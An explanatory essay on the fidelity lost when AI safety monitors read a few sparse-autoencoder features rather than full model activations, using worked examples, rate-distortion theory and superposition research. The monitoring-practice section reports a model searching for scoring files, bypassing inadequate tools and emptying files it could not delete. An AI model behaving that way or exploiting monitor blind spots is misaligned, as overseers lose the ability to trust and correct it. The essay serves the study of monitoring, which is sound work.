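# How much fidelity monitors lose when model internals are compressed to few features

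## What does a monitor read when it reads only a few features?

A large language model computes with long lists of numbers, which can carry information about what the model is doing that never appears in the text it writes. A safety monitor, meaning any system that turns its input into a warning score while the model is being trained or used, can therefore read these numbers as well as the text. Engineers can give the monitor the full list, which no person can interpret by eye, or they can first extract a short list of quantities with names like "security bypass" or "strategic manipulation" and give it those. People can check the short list, but it keeps only part of the information in the full list and may leave out the signs of trouble.

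Reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, is a simpler way to oversee it, but that method is getting weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey, writing for the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that models now do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's internal numbers directly, more urgent. The team used to aim mainly at a complete account of how neural networks work; it now favours research likely to help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly warns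 in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, though it adds that the efficacy and limits of many techniques are poorly understood. That caution applies to white-box monitors too, since the decline of written reasoning is a reason to want them but doesn't show that they work.

### Activations and dense probes

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, called an *activation*. The most important activation here is the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds to. We call it x, and it typically has several thousand entries.

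The most direct way to monitor an activation is a *dense probe*, a simple classifier that reads every entry. Usually it is a logistic regression:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c)

The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant c, and applies the function σ, which maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. To find the weights, engineers collect texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run the model on them, record the activations and fit the regression. The probe takes almost no compute to run. Companies use such probes today. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system in which activation probes form "Layer 0", ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

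A dense probe gives a person very little to inspect. It consists of several thousand weights on unlabeled activations, and when it raises an alarm, nobody can tell from the weights whether it was triggered by deception or by an incidental feature of the training texts, such as their length.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Individual entries of the activation often can't be named for a single concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis holds, the things worth naming are directions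 in the space of activations, which outnumber the entries in x.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list z of mostly zeros, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, and that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took as their baseline, the two steps are:

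z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here W is a table of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each dᵢ is a direction, a list of numbers as long as x. A *feature* is one entry of this dictionary, made up of the direction dᵢ and the number zᵢ, which measures how strongly the feature is active on the current token. The rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions whose features are active.

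Training pulls two ways. The SAE pays a penalty for the squared distance between x and x̂, and a second penalty for the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues replaced the second penalty with a rule called TopK: keep the k largest entries and set all others to zero. The rule fixes directly what other designs reach only by tuning, namely the average number of features that are non-zero on a token. That average is called *L0*. (The letter k will mean something else below, the number of features a monitor reads, so L0 is the safer name for the SAE's own setting.)

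Dictionaries vary in size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on activations with 512 entries. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues has 16 million features and takes its input from GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. This counts as compression because almost all the entries of z are zero on any one token, even though z has far more entries than x. A person who wants to know which features are active on that token has to look at only a few dozen or a few hundred of them and can ignore the millions of others.

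The rebuilt activation is almost never exact. Whatever separates it from the original is the *reconstruction error*, e = x − x̂, and so by definition

activation = reconstruction + reconstruction error, or x = x̂ + e.

The error e has as many entries as the activation x, but no feature describes it. A dense probe reads e as part of x, while a monitor that reads only features has no access to it.

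### A worked example

This example uses an activation with four entries, x = (3, 4, 2, 1), and an SAE with five features, whose names are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, the constants b and c are zero, the encoder computes each feature's value as the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, and the SAE keeps the two largest values.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's result | Kept |
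|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| File permissions | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| French text | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Concealment | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Apology | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0 |

The decoder adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and 2 × (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives x̂ = (3, 4, 2, 0). The identity then reads

(3, 4, 2, 1) = (3, 4, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1).

The rebuilt version is good by the usual measure, since the squared length of the activation is 9 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 30 and the squared length of the error is only 1. Yet that error contains the entire concealment signal. The dictionary has a direction for concealment, but the rebuilt version omits it on this token because two other features were stronger.

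If a monitor reads only the file-permissions feature, it receives a single number, 2. Rebuilding the activation from that number gives (0, 0, 2, 0), which misses 26 of the 30 units of squared length. The SAE accounts for 1 of those 26 units, and reading only one feature accounts for the other 25.

### Two compressions, often confused

People who say that a monitor "reads sparse features" may mean either of two steps. In the first, the SAE describes each token with a few active features, which change from token to token. In the second, the monitor's designers choose a fixed list of features, and the monitor reads that list on every token, whether or not any feature on it is active.

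In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly using the open model Gemma-2-9B. One of their SAEs has about 131,000 features, of which an average of 114 are active on a token (its L0). Their probes read k = 16 features when the aim was easy interpretation and k = 128 when it was performance. Sixteen features are roughly one in 8,000 of the SAE's total. Although 128 exceeds the L0, the 128 features a probe reads need not include all those active on a given token.

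To pick the list, Kantamneni and colleagues computed each feature's average activation on the positive training examples and on the negative ones, and took the k features with the largest gap between the two averages:

gapᵢ = |mean of zᵢ over positives − mean of zᵢ over negatives|

They then fitted a logistic regression on those k numbers alone. This kind of classifier is called a *sparse probe*. It works the same way as a dense probe, but its input is k chosen features instead of the full activation. When k = 1, it amounts to a threshold on one feature.

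When a monitor misses something, it matters which compression lost the signal. If no active feature carried it, as with concealment in the example, a longer list would not have helped, and the remedy is to use a different SAE or examine the SAE's error directly. If an active feature carried the signal but was not on the list, the loss came from the selection rather than the SAE.

### Three kinds of fidelity

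How much a compressed description loses depends on what it is meant to preserve, which could be the activation's numerical values, the model's subsequent behavior, or the information the monitor needs. Researchers measure each of these separately.

Closeness to the activation is the easiest to compute. The standard measure is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

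The double bars stand for length, and x̄ is the average activation over the whole dataset. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as normalised mean-squared error. In the worked example, if the average activation were zero, this token would contribute an error of 1 against a variance of 30, or about 3 percent. FVU counts every unit of squared length equally, regardless of what the model uses it for. Gao and colleagues add that a low FVU can be uninformative, because an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own feature, and nobody would learn anything from it.

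Researchers test whether the description preserves the model's behaviour by running the model on ordinary text with the activation at one layer replaced by the SAE's x̂. They measure how much this raises the model's next-token prediction loss, and the increase is called the *downstream loss*. Unlike FVU, it depends on how much later layers use each direction, so a small error in a direction they depend on raises it more than a large error in a direction they barely use.

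Some authors report downstream loss as a percentage "recovered", where 0% is the loss of the model with that layer's activations set to zero. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Downstream loss is also of limited use for safety because it is an average over ordinary text, so it could hardly change even if the reconstruction lost a concept that matters on one token in a million.

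The fidelity that ultimately matters for a monitor is fidelity to the label, harmful or harmless. The usual measure is *AUROC*, which Kantamneni and colleagues define as the likelihood that a classifier scores a positive example above a negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if a monitor gives three harmful transcripts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful transcript scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs. The exception is 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

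AUROC has the advantage of not requiring an alarm threshold, but a monitor in service needs one, usually a strict one. If it wrongly flags one percent of a million harmless transcripts, someone has to handle 10,000 false alarms. Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false-positive rates.

The worked example shows that a reconstruction's closeness to the original does not determine whether a monitor can recover the label. If the harmless counterpart of (3, 4, 2, 1) is (3, 4, 2, 0), the cases differ only in whether something is being concealed. The SAE produces the same two active features, with values 5 and 2, for both. No monitor that reads only those features can separate the cases, so its AUROC is 0.5, although the reconstruction misses only a thirtieth of the squared length. A dense probe with its weight on the fourth entry separates them perfectly. If the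 harmless counterpart is instead (3, 4, 0, 1), the cases differ in file permissions, and the monitor that reads one feature and discards 26/30 of the squared length has an AUROC of 1.0. Neither FVU nor downstream loss shows in advance which of these situations a real monitor is in.

### Why anyone compresses

A dense probe has access to everything the features contain and more, and in practice it often detects better, as Kantamneni and colleagues found on average across their tasks. The case for features therefore rests on people being able to examine them. For each feature, researchers can collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or another model can write a short description of what those passages share. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for a probe meant to recognise the phrase "living room". One of its eight features responded to mentions of living rooms. Another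 responded to "objects and materials related to scientific experiments", which is irrelevant to the task and which no one could have spotted among the weights of a dense probe.

A feature's label can mislead, however. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature, from earlier work, that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scored well on an automated test of explanations because it covers every case in which the feature fires, even though it also covers a great many in which the feature does not. A reviewer who trusts such a broad label will believe that the monitor detects more than it does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced another way to make activations readable, the natural language autoencoder, which translates an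 activation into ordinary sentences.

The other attraction of an SAE is that it learns its features from unlabelled text. Training a dense probe for deception requires examples that someone has marked as deceptive, and confirmed examples are scarce for the behaviour that worries safety teams most. An SAE learns its dictionary without them, and the dictionary may include concepts that nobody thought to label. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature among the possible uses of their method. Finding which of the many thousands of features corresponds to deception still requires some labels. The usual method is to compare texts that contain the concept with texts that lack it, which takes far fewer examples than training a probe would, and a language model can write them.

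### Feature monitoring in practice

Anthropic has run a monitor of this sort on a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (April 2026) describes how the company monitored the model's internals during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The team trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. An automated pipeline then identified features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, using contrasting pairs of texts it had built for them. The team added other features that had stood out when they read individual transcripts.

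The pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each chosen feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript when that maximum reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a level that only about one in a hundred calibration transcripts reached. This adds a compression over time to the two described above, because a transcript of many thousands of tokens is reduced to one number per feature. A brief spike is enough to raise a flag, which suits rare misconduct, but long transcripts have more chances to be flagged than short ones.

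The threshold involves no judgement about harm, and each feature will flag roughly one percent of ordinary transcripts whatever they contain. If fifty features fired independently, about 40 percent of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one. Most of the work of finding concerning transcripts therefore comes after flagging. A Claude-based pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded those in which a feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. It filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst clusters by hand.

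Anthropic gives three examples out of many. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the filesystem for files about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, the model had a task to do in a web browser and concluded that its tools were inadequate. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active as it opened the application finder and ran shell commands from there. In the third, the model had to delete files, but a bug in the training environment left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this. The solution was valid, and a reviewer who saw only the outcome might have overlooked it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions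 that it internally represents as moral ones.

These cases are good evidence that a few named features can lead people to real problems, but they provide little evidence about fidelity. Anthropic describes what the pipeline caught but doesn't estimate what it missed, and it didn't run a dense probe over the same transcripts for comparison. The features are also an indirect sign of misconduct. In a separate analysis of destructive actions, Anthropic found that features related to transgression sometimes made such an action more likely, and sometimes made it less likely by making the transgression salient enough that the model held back or refused. An active feature of this kind shows that the model represents an action as a violation, but not whether the model will take that action.

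Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline revealed, but it never used the feature activations directly as a training signal. In its later audits, the internal readings go through more interpretation before the verdict. cheema (2026) describes this process in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post that quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires readings that link an internal state to a specific choice or action. For evaluation awareness, 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6.

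## How much of an activation must be lost when it is described by a few features?

The number of features in a description does not determine how much of an activation it can preserve. A single number with unlimited decimal places could hold every entry of the activation by interleaving their digits, while a hundred numbers each rounded to "high" or "low" hold only a hundred bits. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, therefore measures the size of a description in bits. It gives the smallest average error possible for a given size, whether the description consists of features, sentences or anything else.

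### The rate-distortion function

Suppose a sender sees the activation x and has to send a message from which a receiver will rebuild it as x̂. The *rate* is the number of bits in the message. The *distortion* is the average error of what the receiver rebuilds, measured here as squared distance. The *rate-distortion function* R(D) is the lowest rate that keeps the distortion at or below D:

R(D) = minimum of I(x; x̂), over all rules for producing x̂ from x whose average ‖x − x̂‖² is at most D

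I(x; x̂) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that x̂ reveals about x. If x is equally likely to be any of eight things (3 bits of uncertainty) and x̂ narrows it down to two (1 bit), the mutual information is 2 bits. The minimum is over every possible rule, so no SAE can do better, however long it trains.

For a number with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and variance σ², the function has a simple form:

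R(D) = ½ log₂(σ² / D)

This holds as long as D is below σ². When D is larger, no message is needed, because always guessing the average gives an error of σ². Solving for D gives D = σ²/4ᴿ, so each extra bit cuts the error by a factor of four, but no finite number of bits brings it to zero. If the variance is 16, one bit leaves an error of 4, two bits leave 1 and three leave 0.25.

Simple codes fall short of this limit. *Rate Distortion Theory* (Cover and Thomas) gives the example of describing a single Gaussian number with variance 1 using one bit. The best code sends the number's sign, and the receiver guesses 0.7979 or −0.7979. The error is about 0.36, compared with a limit of 0.25. Closing the gap requires encoding many numbers together. Learned codes also need enough data. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) studied a simple compressing network and found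 that its curve matched the Gaussian one with unlimited training data, but getting close to it at high rates took large datasets.

The Gaussian formula also describes the worst case, because any other distribution with the same variance needs fewer bits for the same error (Girod, *Rate Distortion Theory*, lecture slides). SAEs could therefore do better than this formula, since activations built from a few active features at a time are far from Gaussian.

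### Why weak directions get no bits

The sender has to divide the bits among an activation's many entries. If the entries vary together, the sender first rotates the activation into directions that vary independently. TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* describes this rotation as the basis of a standard compression method. Each bit spent on a direction cuts the remaining error there by a factor of four, so the next bit should always go to the direction with the most error left.

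For example, four independent Gaussian directions might have variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. The first bit goes to the direction with the largest variance and cuts its error from 16 to 4. Two directions now have an error of 4, and one more bit for each brings both down to 1. After three bits, the errors are 1, 1, 1 and 0.25.

Engineers call this *reverse water-filling*. They pick a water level, and each direction with a variance above it gets just enough bits to reduce its error to that level. The other directions get no bits, so their error equals their full variance. Lecture slides from Linköping University state the rule for any number of directions. The table shows the result for two water levels.

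| Variance | Bits at level 1 | Error at level 1 | Bits at level 0.25 | Error at level 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total: 21.25 | 3 | 3.25 | 6 | 1 |

Three bits leave 3.25 of the 21.25 units of variance unexplained, or about 15 percent. Six bits reduce that to 5 percent, but none of them go to the direction with the least variance. If a warning sign lies in that direction, even the best possible three-bit or six-bit code loses it completely.

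A fixed list of features loses whatever lies outside it. Even with unlimited precision, a monitor that reads only the strongest direction misses 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25 units, more than the 3.25 units lost when the sender divides three bits between two directions.

Information spread thinly over many directions can also be lost. Sixty-four directions with a variance of 0.25 each have a total variance of 16, as much as the strongest direction in the table, but at a water level of 1 they get no bits. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) similarly describes activations during reasoning as one stable direction plus variation spread over many others, and argues that sparsity suppresses the spread-out part.

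The rule discards less when activations fall into distinct clusters, such as code and conversation. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) extends it to that case. Each cluster has its own variances, but the same water level applies to all clusters. A direction that hardly varies in most text can therefore still get bits in the one cluster where it varies a lot. An SAE is similar in that its active features change from token to token.

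All of this treats every unit of squared error as equally bad. An information bottleneck, a code that keeps whatever predicts a chosen label, would divide its bits differently.

### Counting the bits in a sparse code

The SAE's message for a token has two parts, the names of the active features and their strengths. If the dictionary has n features, L0 of them are active, and each strength takes b bits, the total is

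bits = log₂(n choose L0) + L0 × b

where "n choose L0" is the number of different sets of L0 features that the dictionary allows.

If a description lists L0 = 64 features out of n = 16,384 and records each feature's strength with b = 8 bits, naming one feature takes 14 bits and naming all 64 takes 896 bits. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves log₂(64!) ≈ 296 bits and leaves about 600. The strengths take another 64 × 8 = 512 bits, for a total of about 1,112 bits.

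A token's activation in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 768 entries. At the usual 16 bits per entry, that is 12,288 bits, eleven times as many as the sparse code uses. The sparse probes of the previous section, which read 16 fixed features, compress the activation much more. Sixteen strengths at 8 bits each take up at most 128 bits per token, and the feature names need no bits because the list never changes.

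*BitSparse* (2026), a paper on storing sparse activations compactly, gives an entropy formula that serves as a check. The formula treats each entry as independently zero or non-zero, so the number of active features can vary, and it gives about 604 bits for the names in this example.

By this count, a larger dictionary adds little. Doubling the number of features adds only one bit per active feature, or 64 bits here. In Gao and colleagues' extreme SAE, which has one feature for every possible activation, identifying the single active feature takes an enormous number of bits.

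Sparse codes also preserve rare signals better than the water level would suggest. A signal that has strength 10 on one token in 10,000 and is absent otherwise has a variance of about 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01. This is far below a water level of 1, so the Gaussian rule would drop it. But reporting whether the signal is present takes only about 0.0015 bits per token on average, because the answer is nearly always no. This removes nearly 7 units of error per bit, while the next bit used on the Gaussian directions at that water level removes about 1.4 units. A signal of strength 1 would remove only 0.07 units per bit, so a good code would leave it out. The break-even strength is roughly 4.5 for a signal on one token in 10,000 and only 5.4 for one token in a million. By this measure, weakness is a much bigger handicap than rarity, provided the dictionary has a feature for the signal.

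The comparison between 1,112 and 12,288 bits omits something important, however. The sparse code leaves a reconstruction error, and the raw activation doesn't. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use a fuller count with four parts:

bits = names of the active features + strengths + what it takes to correct the remaining error down to a chosen tolerance + each token's share of the dictionary

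An experiment on DINOv3, a model that processes images, set the tolerance for distortion. Its activations were rounded more and more coarsely to find when simple classifiers reading them began to fail. Classifying images and outlining objects worked almost as well with 20 percent of the variance gone, but estimating depth required 90 percent of the variance to keep 95 percent of its accuracy. The tolerable distortion therefore depends on the task, and a safety monitor would need its own test.

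Fel and colleagues also found that they could name features in fewer bits by grouping directions into blocks and naming only the active blocks. In the example above, grouping the 16,384 directions into 4,096 blocks of four, with 16 blocks active, would shorten the names from 600 bits to about 148. On DINOv3, their blocks gave shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions worked best. This suggests that some of the length of a sparse code comes from describing a concept with several dimensions as if it were several separate concepts. They tested only a vision model, so the best block size for a language model may be different.

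*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) measured how many bits per token a trained compressor needs to preserve GPT-2 Small's text predictions. Deeper layers needed more bits for the same prediction quality. Compressing activations to the same number of bits can therefore reduce prediction quality more at a late layer than at an early one, which matters for monitors that read features from later layers.

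### Choosing an SAE by its description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, introduced the idea of judging SAEs by bits. They propose training several SAEs to the same reconstruction error and choosing the one with the shortest description, following the *minimum description length* principle, which favours the most compact account of the data. They bound the length of a token's description by

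L0 × (b + log₂ n)

This is slightly more than the count above because it also pays for the order of the list.

The main example from Ayonrinde and colleagues is an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average. With 7 bits per strength, the bound gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. For an extreme SAE with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, they report 13,993 bits. This last figure seems to be a mistake, because naming one of those features takes about 1,999 bits, and they multiply this by 7 where their formula adds 7. Adding 7 would give about 2,006 bits. With that correction, the ordinary SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but its margin over the extreme SAE is much smaller.

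The comparison with the raw activation is also less favourable than it looks. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that it is slightly unfair, since the SAE explains only 93 percent of the variance. Rate-distortion theory shows how much that matters. If all 768 entries were independent Gaussians with equal variance, the hardest case there is, an ideal code with an error of 7 percent would need

768 × ½ log₂(1 / 0.07) ≈ 1,470 bits

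So any activation with 768 entries, whatever its structure, can in principle be described in 1,470 bits at that level of error. Most of the reduction from 5,376 bits to 1,405 therefore comes from discarding 7 percent of the variance rather than from using features. Without the bits that encode the order of the names, the SAE's description takes about 1,100 bits, a quarter less than the worst case. This smaller reduction is better evidence that the SAE has found real structure, although a code that used only the unequal variances of GPT-2's directions would also need fewer than 1,470 bits.

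This work's more lasting contribution is to show that L0, the average number of active features per token, can fall while the number of bits needed to describe them rises. Suppose two concepts, A and B, each appear independently on 10 percent of tokens. An SAE with one feature for each concept has an L0 of 0.2. An SAE with three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both", has an L0 of 0.19, because a token with both concepts needs one feature instead of two. The three-feature version is therefore better by L0. But if each feature's on-off signal is coded separately, it takes 0.954 bits per token, while the two-feature version takes 0.938. If the concepts nearly always appeared together, the three-feature version would take fewer bits as well.

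An SAE trained only for low L0 will tend to split concepts into special cases, even when this makes the description longer and the list of features messier to read. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that readers also need to understand each feature separately, without checking which others are active, and that a short description doesn't guarantee this.

Their evidence that shorter descriptions are more interpretable is thin. They tested the selection method only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The SAE with the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes, while sparser SAEs memorised whole digits and denser ones learned small fragments. The GPT-2 figures were calculated from an existing SAE, and they do not prove that description length selects the best features for a language model.

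### Superposition as compression inside the model

The activation is already a compressed version of what the model is working with. Under superposition, concepts have to share dimensions, which can lose information before any SAE or monitor processes the activation.

A layer with two neurons can represent five concepts if their directions are 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. To read a concept, we take the dot product of the activation with its direction, subtract 0.31 and set negative results to zero. If only one concept is active, with strength 1, its reading is weakened to 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The subtraction removes the interference of 0.31 that each of its two neighbours picks up, and the other two concepts also read zero.

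When two concepts that are not neighbours are active together, their directions partly cancel. Both readings fall to zero, and the concept between them reads 0.31 although it is absent. The middle concept alone at strength 0.62 would produce the same activation, so a dense probe could not distinguish the two cases either. This arrangement works only because such coincidences are rare. If each concept appears independently on one token in 100, a given pair appears together on one in 10,000.

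Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the idea into a measurement. They train an SAE on a layer and compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many samples. From the entropy of the shares they get a number of effective features:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), F = eᴴ

Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. A value above 1 means features must share neurons. Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4, but if one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, F is only 1.18. The measure therefore gives very little weight to rare or weak features, including any that a safety team might want to monitor.

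To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues built 100 toy models that squeeze 20 features through 5 neurons. The superposition they computed from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken from the models' weights. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 SAE features were active, and F, the number of effective features, was 5,600. Elsewhere in the paper they put the peak at 10,000 effective features, about 20 times the number of neurons. The absolute numbers depend heavily on the SAE. In one experiment with a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as the dictionary grew. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings.

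They also found that superposition fails in small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, which need nearly all their features on every input. As the researchers reduced these models' dimensions, the number of neurons eventually fell to the number of effective features. Beyond that point, performance got worse and then collapsed. A layer can't represent more features than it has neurons if the features are all active at once.

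Bereska and colleagues write SAE training as a rate-distortion problem in which the rate is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute strengths, rather than a number of bits. If every direction in the dictionary is made ten times shorter and every strength ten times larger, the SAE rebuilds the same activations and carries the same information, but its L1 sum is ten times higher. Using the L1 sum as the rate therefore makes sense only if the lengths of the directions are fixed, and even then it ignores the bits needed to specify which features are active.

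In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (June 2026), Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner give a more rigorous result about superposition. They analyse a network that compresses n inputs, each non-zero with probability p, into d neurons, then reconstructs them by raising each output to an odd power m. They prove bounds on how much the network can reduce squared error compared with always outputting zero. The reduction is of order pd without superposition, and of order pdᵐ with superposition and very sparse inputs.

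With d = 10, m = 3 and p = 0.001, these quantities are 0.01 and 1, so superposition helps about a hundredfold, up to constant factors that the theorem leaves open. But the inputs have a total variance of order pn, which is 6 for 6,000 inputs. Even with superposition, the network recovers only a fraction of order dᵐ/n of that variance, which shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Sparsity greatly raises the limit on what a layer can hold but does not remove it. The proof assumes that inputs are independent and equally important and that the same weights compress and reconstruct them, and the bounds are tight only when inputs are very sparse. The theorem describes how a model might pack concepts into a layer, and it does not directly bound the error of an SAE that unpacks them.

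### The price of clean features

A monitor's features should be accurate and few, but each should also stand for a single concept, or people will misread them. Researchers call such features *monosemantic* and features that mix concepts *polysemantic*. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add this third requirement to rate-distortion theory. They measure polysemanticity by comparing each feature's direction with the directions of the true concepts:

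P = average over features of (1 − the largest squared cosine with any true concept)

A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to polysemanticity, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5. The *rate-distortion-polysemanticity function* is the lowest rate at which an SAE can keep its distortion below D₀ and its polysemanticity below P₀. The researchers measure rate by L0, the number of active features, so each active feature adds one unit regardless of the dictionary's size.

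The paper's most general theorem is that lowering the limit on polysemanticity can never reduce the rate or distortion required. It holds for any data, because a stricter limit only removes SAEs from the set of candidates. But the theorem allows the required rate and distortion to stay the same, so it does not prove the paper's claim that greater monosemanticity is "never a free lunch".

To show that the cost can be real, Mencattini and colleagues turn to a simplified world. Concepts are either present or absent, their directions are perpendicular, and every feature is a plain sum of concepts. Under these assumptions, any monosemantic SAE that never reports an absent concept satisfies

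distortion + L0 = average number of concepts present

Each extra active feature removes exactly one unit of error. A feature that combines two concepts can remove two.

Suppose an SAE has room for only two features and is run on a sample of 100 tokens. French text appears alone on 20 of them, shell commands alone on 3, concealment alone on 1, and shell commands and concealment together on 5. The best monosemantic SAE has features for French and shell commands, the two most common concepts. Its features fire 28 times, and its error is 6 because it misses concealment on all 6 tokens where concealment occurs. Replacing the shell feature with one for "shell commands together with concealment" reduces the firings to 25 and the error to 4. The mixed feature does better on both measures because the two concepts often appear together.

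It would also make a better concealment monitor, since it catches five of the six cases and the clean dictionary catches none. A person who saw its label, "shell commands", would not know that it detects concealment. With a third feature, the SAE could represent every concept separately and without error, but this would take 34 firings.

Mencattini and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much higher a clean SAE's rate must be to match the error of a mixed SAE. The bound applies when the mixed SAE is the best available at its rate and no clean SAE matches its error at that rate. It grows with the average number of concepts present. In experiments on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, limiting polysemanticity raised the rate and distortion. Twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so this is some evidence that the effect holds outside the proof's assumptions.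 The effect is harder to test on real activations, because nobody knows the true concepts and P cannot be computed.

The researchers therefore audited nine substitute measures on existing SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They compared pairs in which one SAE had fewer active features or less error than the other and was no worse on the other count, and they expected that SAE to score as more polysemantic. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of features, a measure based on automatically written descriptions ranked 89 percent of pairs in the opposite order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Sparse probing did best, with 35 percent in the opposite order, but this rose to 71 percent on SAEs of the older ReLU design. These failures are difficult to interpret because the theorem applies to the best possible SAE within each limit, not to any two particular SAEs. A poorly trained SAE can have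 more active features, a larger error and more mixed concepts at once.

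## When does losing part of the activation mean losing the warning?

As the concealment example showed, a monitor can lose its whole signal when the reconstruction error is small and keep all of it when the error is large, so squared error can't measure what a monitor loses.

Mutual information can measure whether the warning is lost. Let x be the activation, z whatever the monitor reads, and y the label, harmful or harmless. The mutual information I(x; y) is the number of bits of information the activation contains about the label. If harmful and harmless cases are equally common, the label has one bit of uncertainty, so I(x; y) is between 0 and 1 bit.

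### Processing cannot add information

An SAE computes its features from the activation alone, so anything z reveals about the label must have come through x. For every such chain, y → x → z, the *data processing inequality* holds:

I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y)

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the same result for error rates. The best possible classifier that reads z makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier that reads x. This applies at every stage of a feature monitor. Encoding the activation, picking k features and keeping only each feature's maximum over a transcript can each discard information about the label, and no later stage can recover it.

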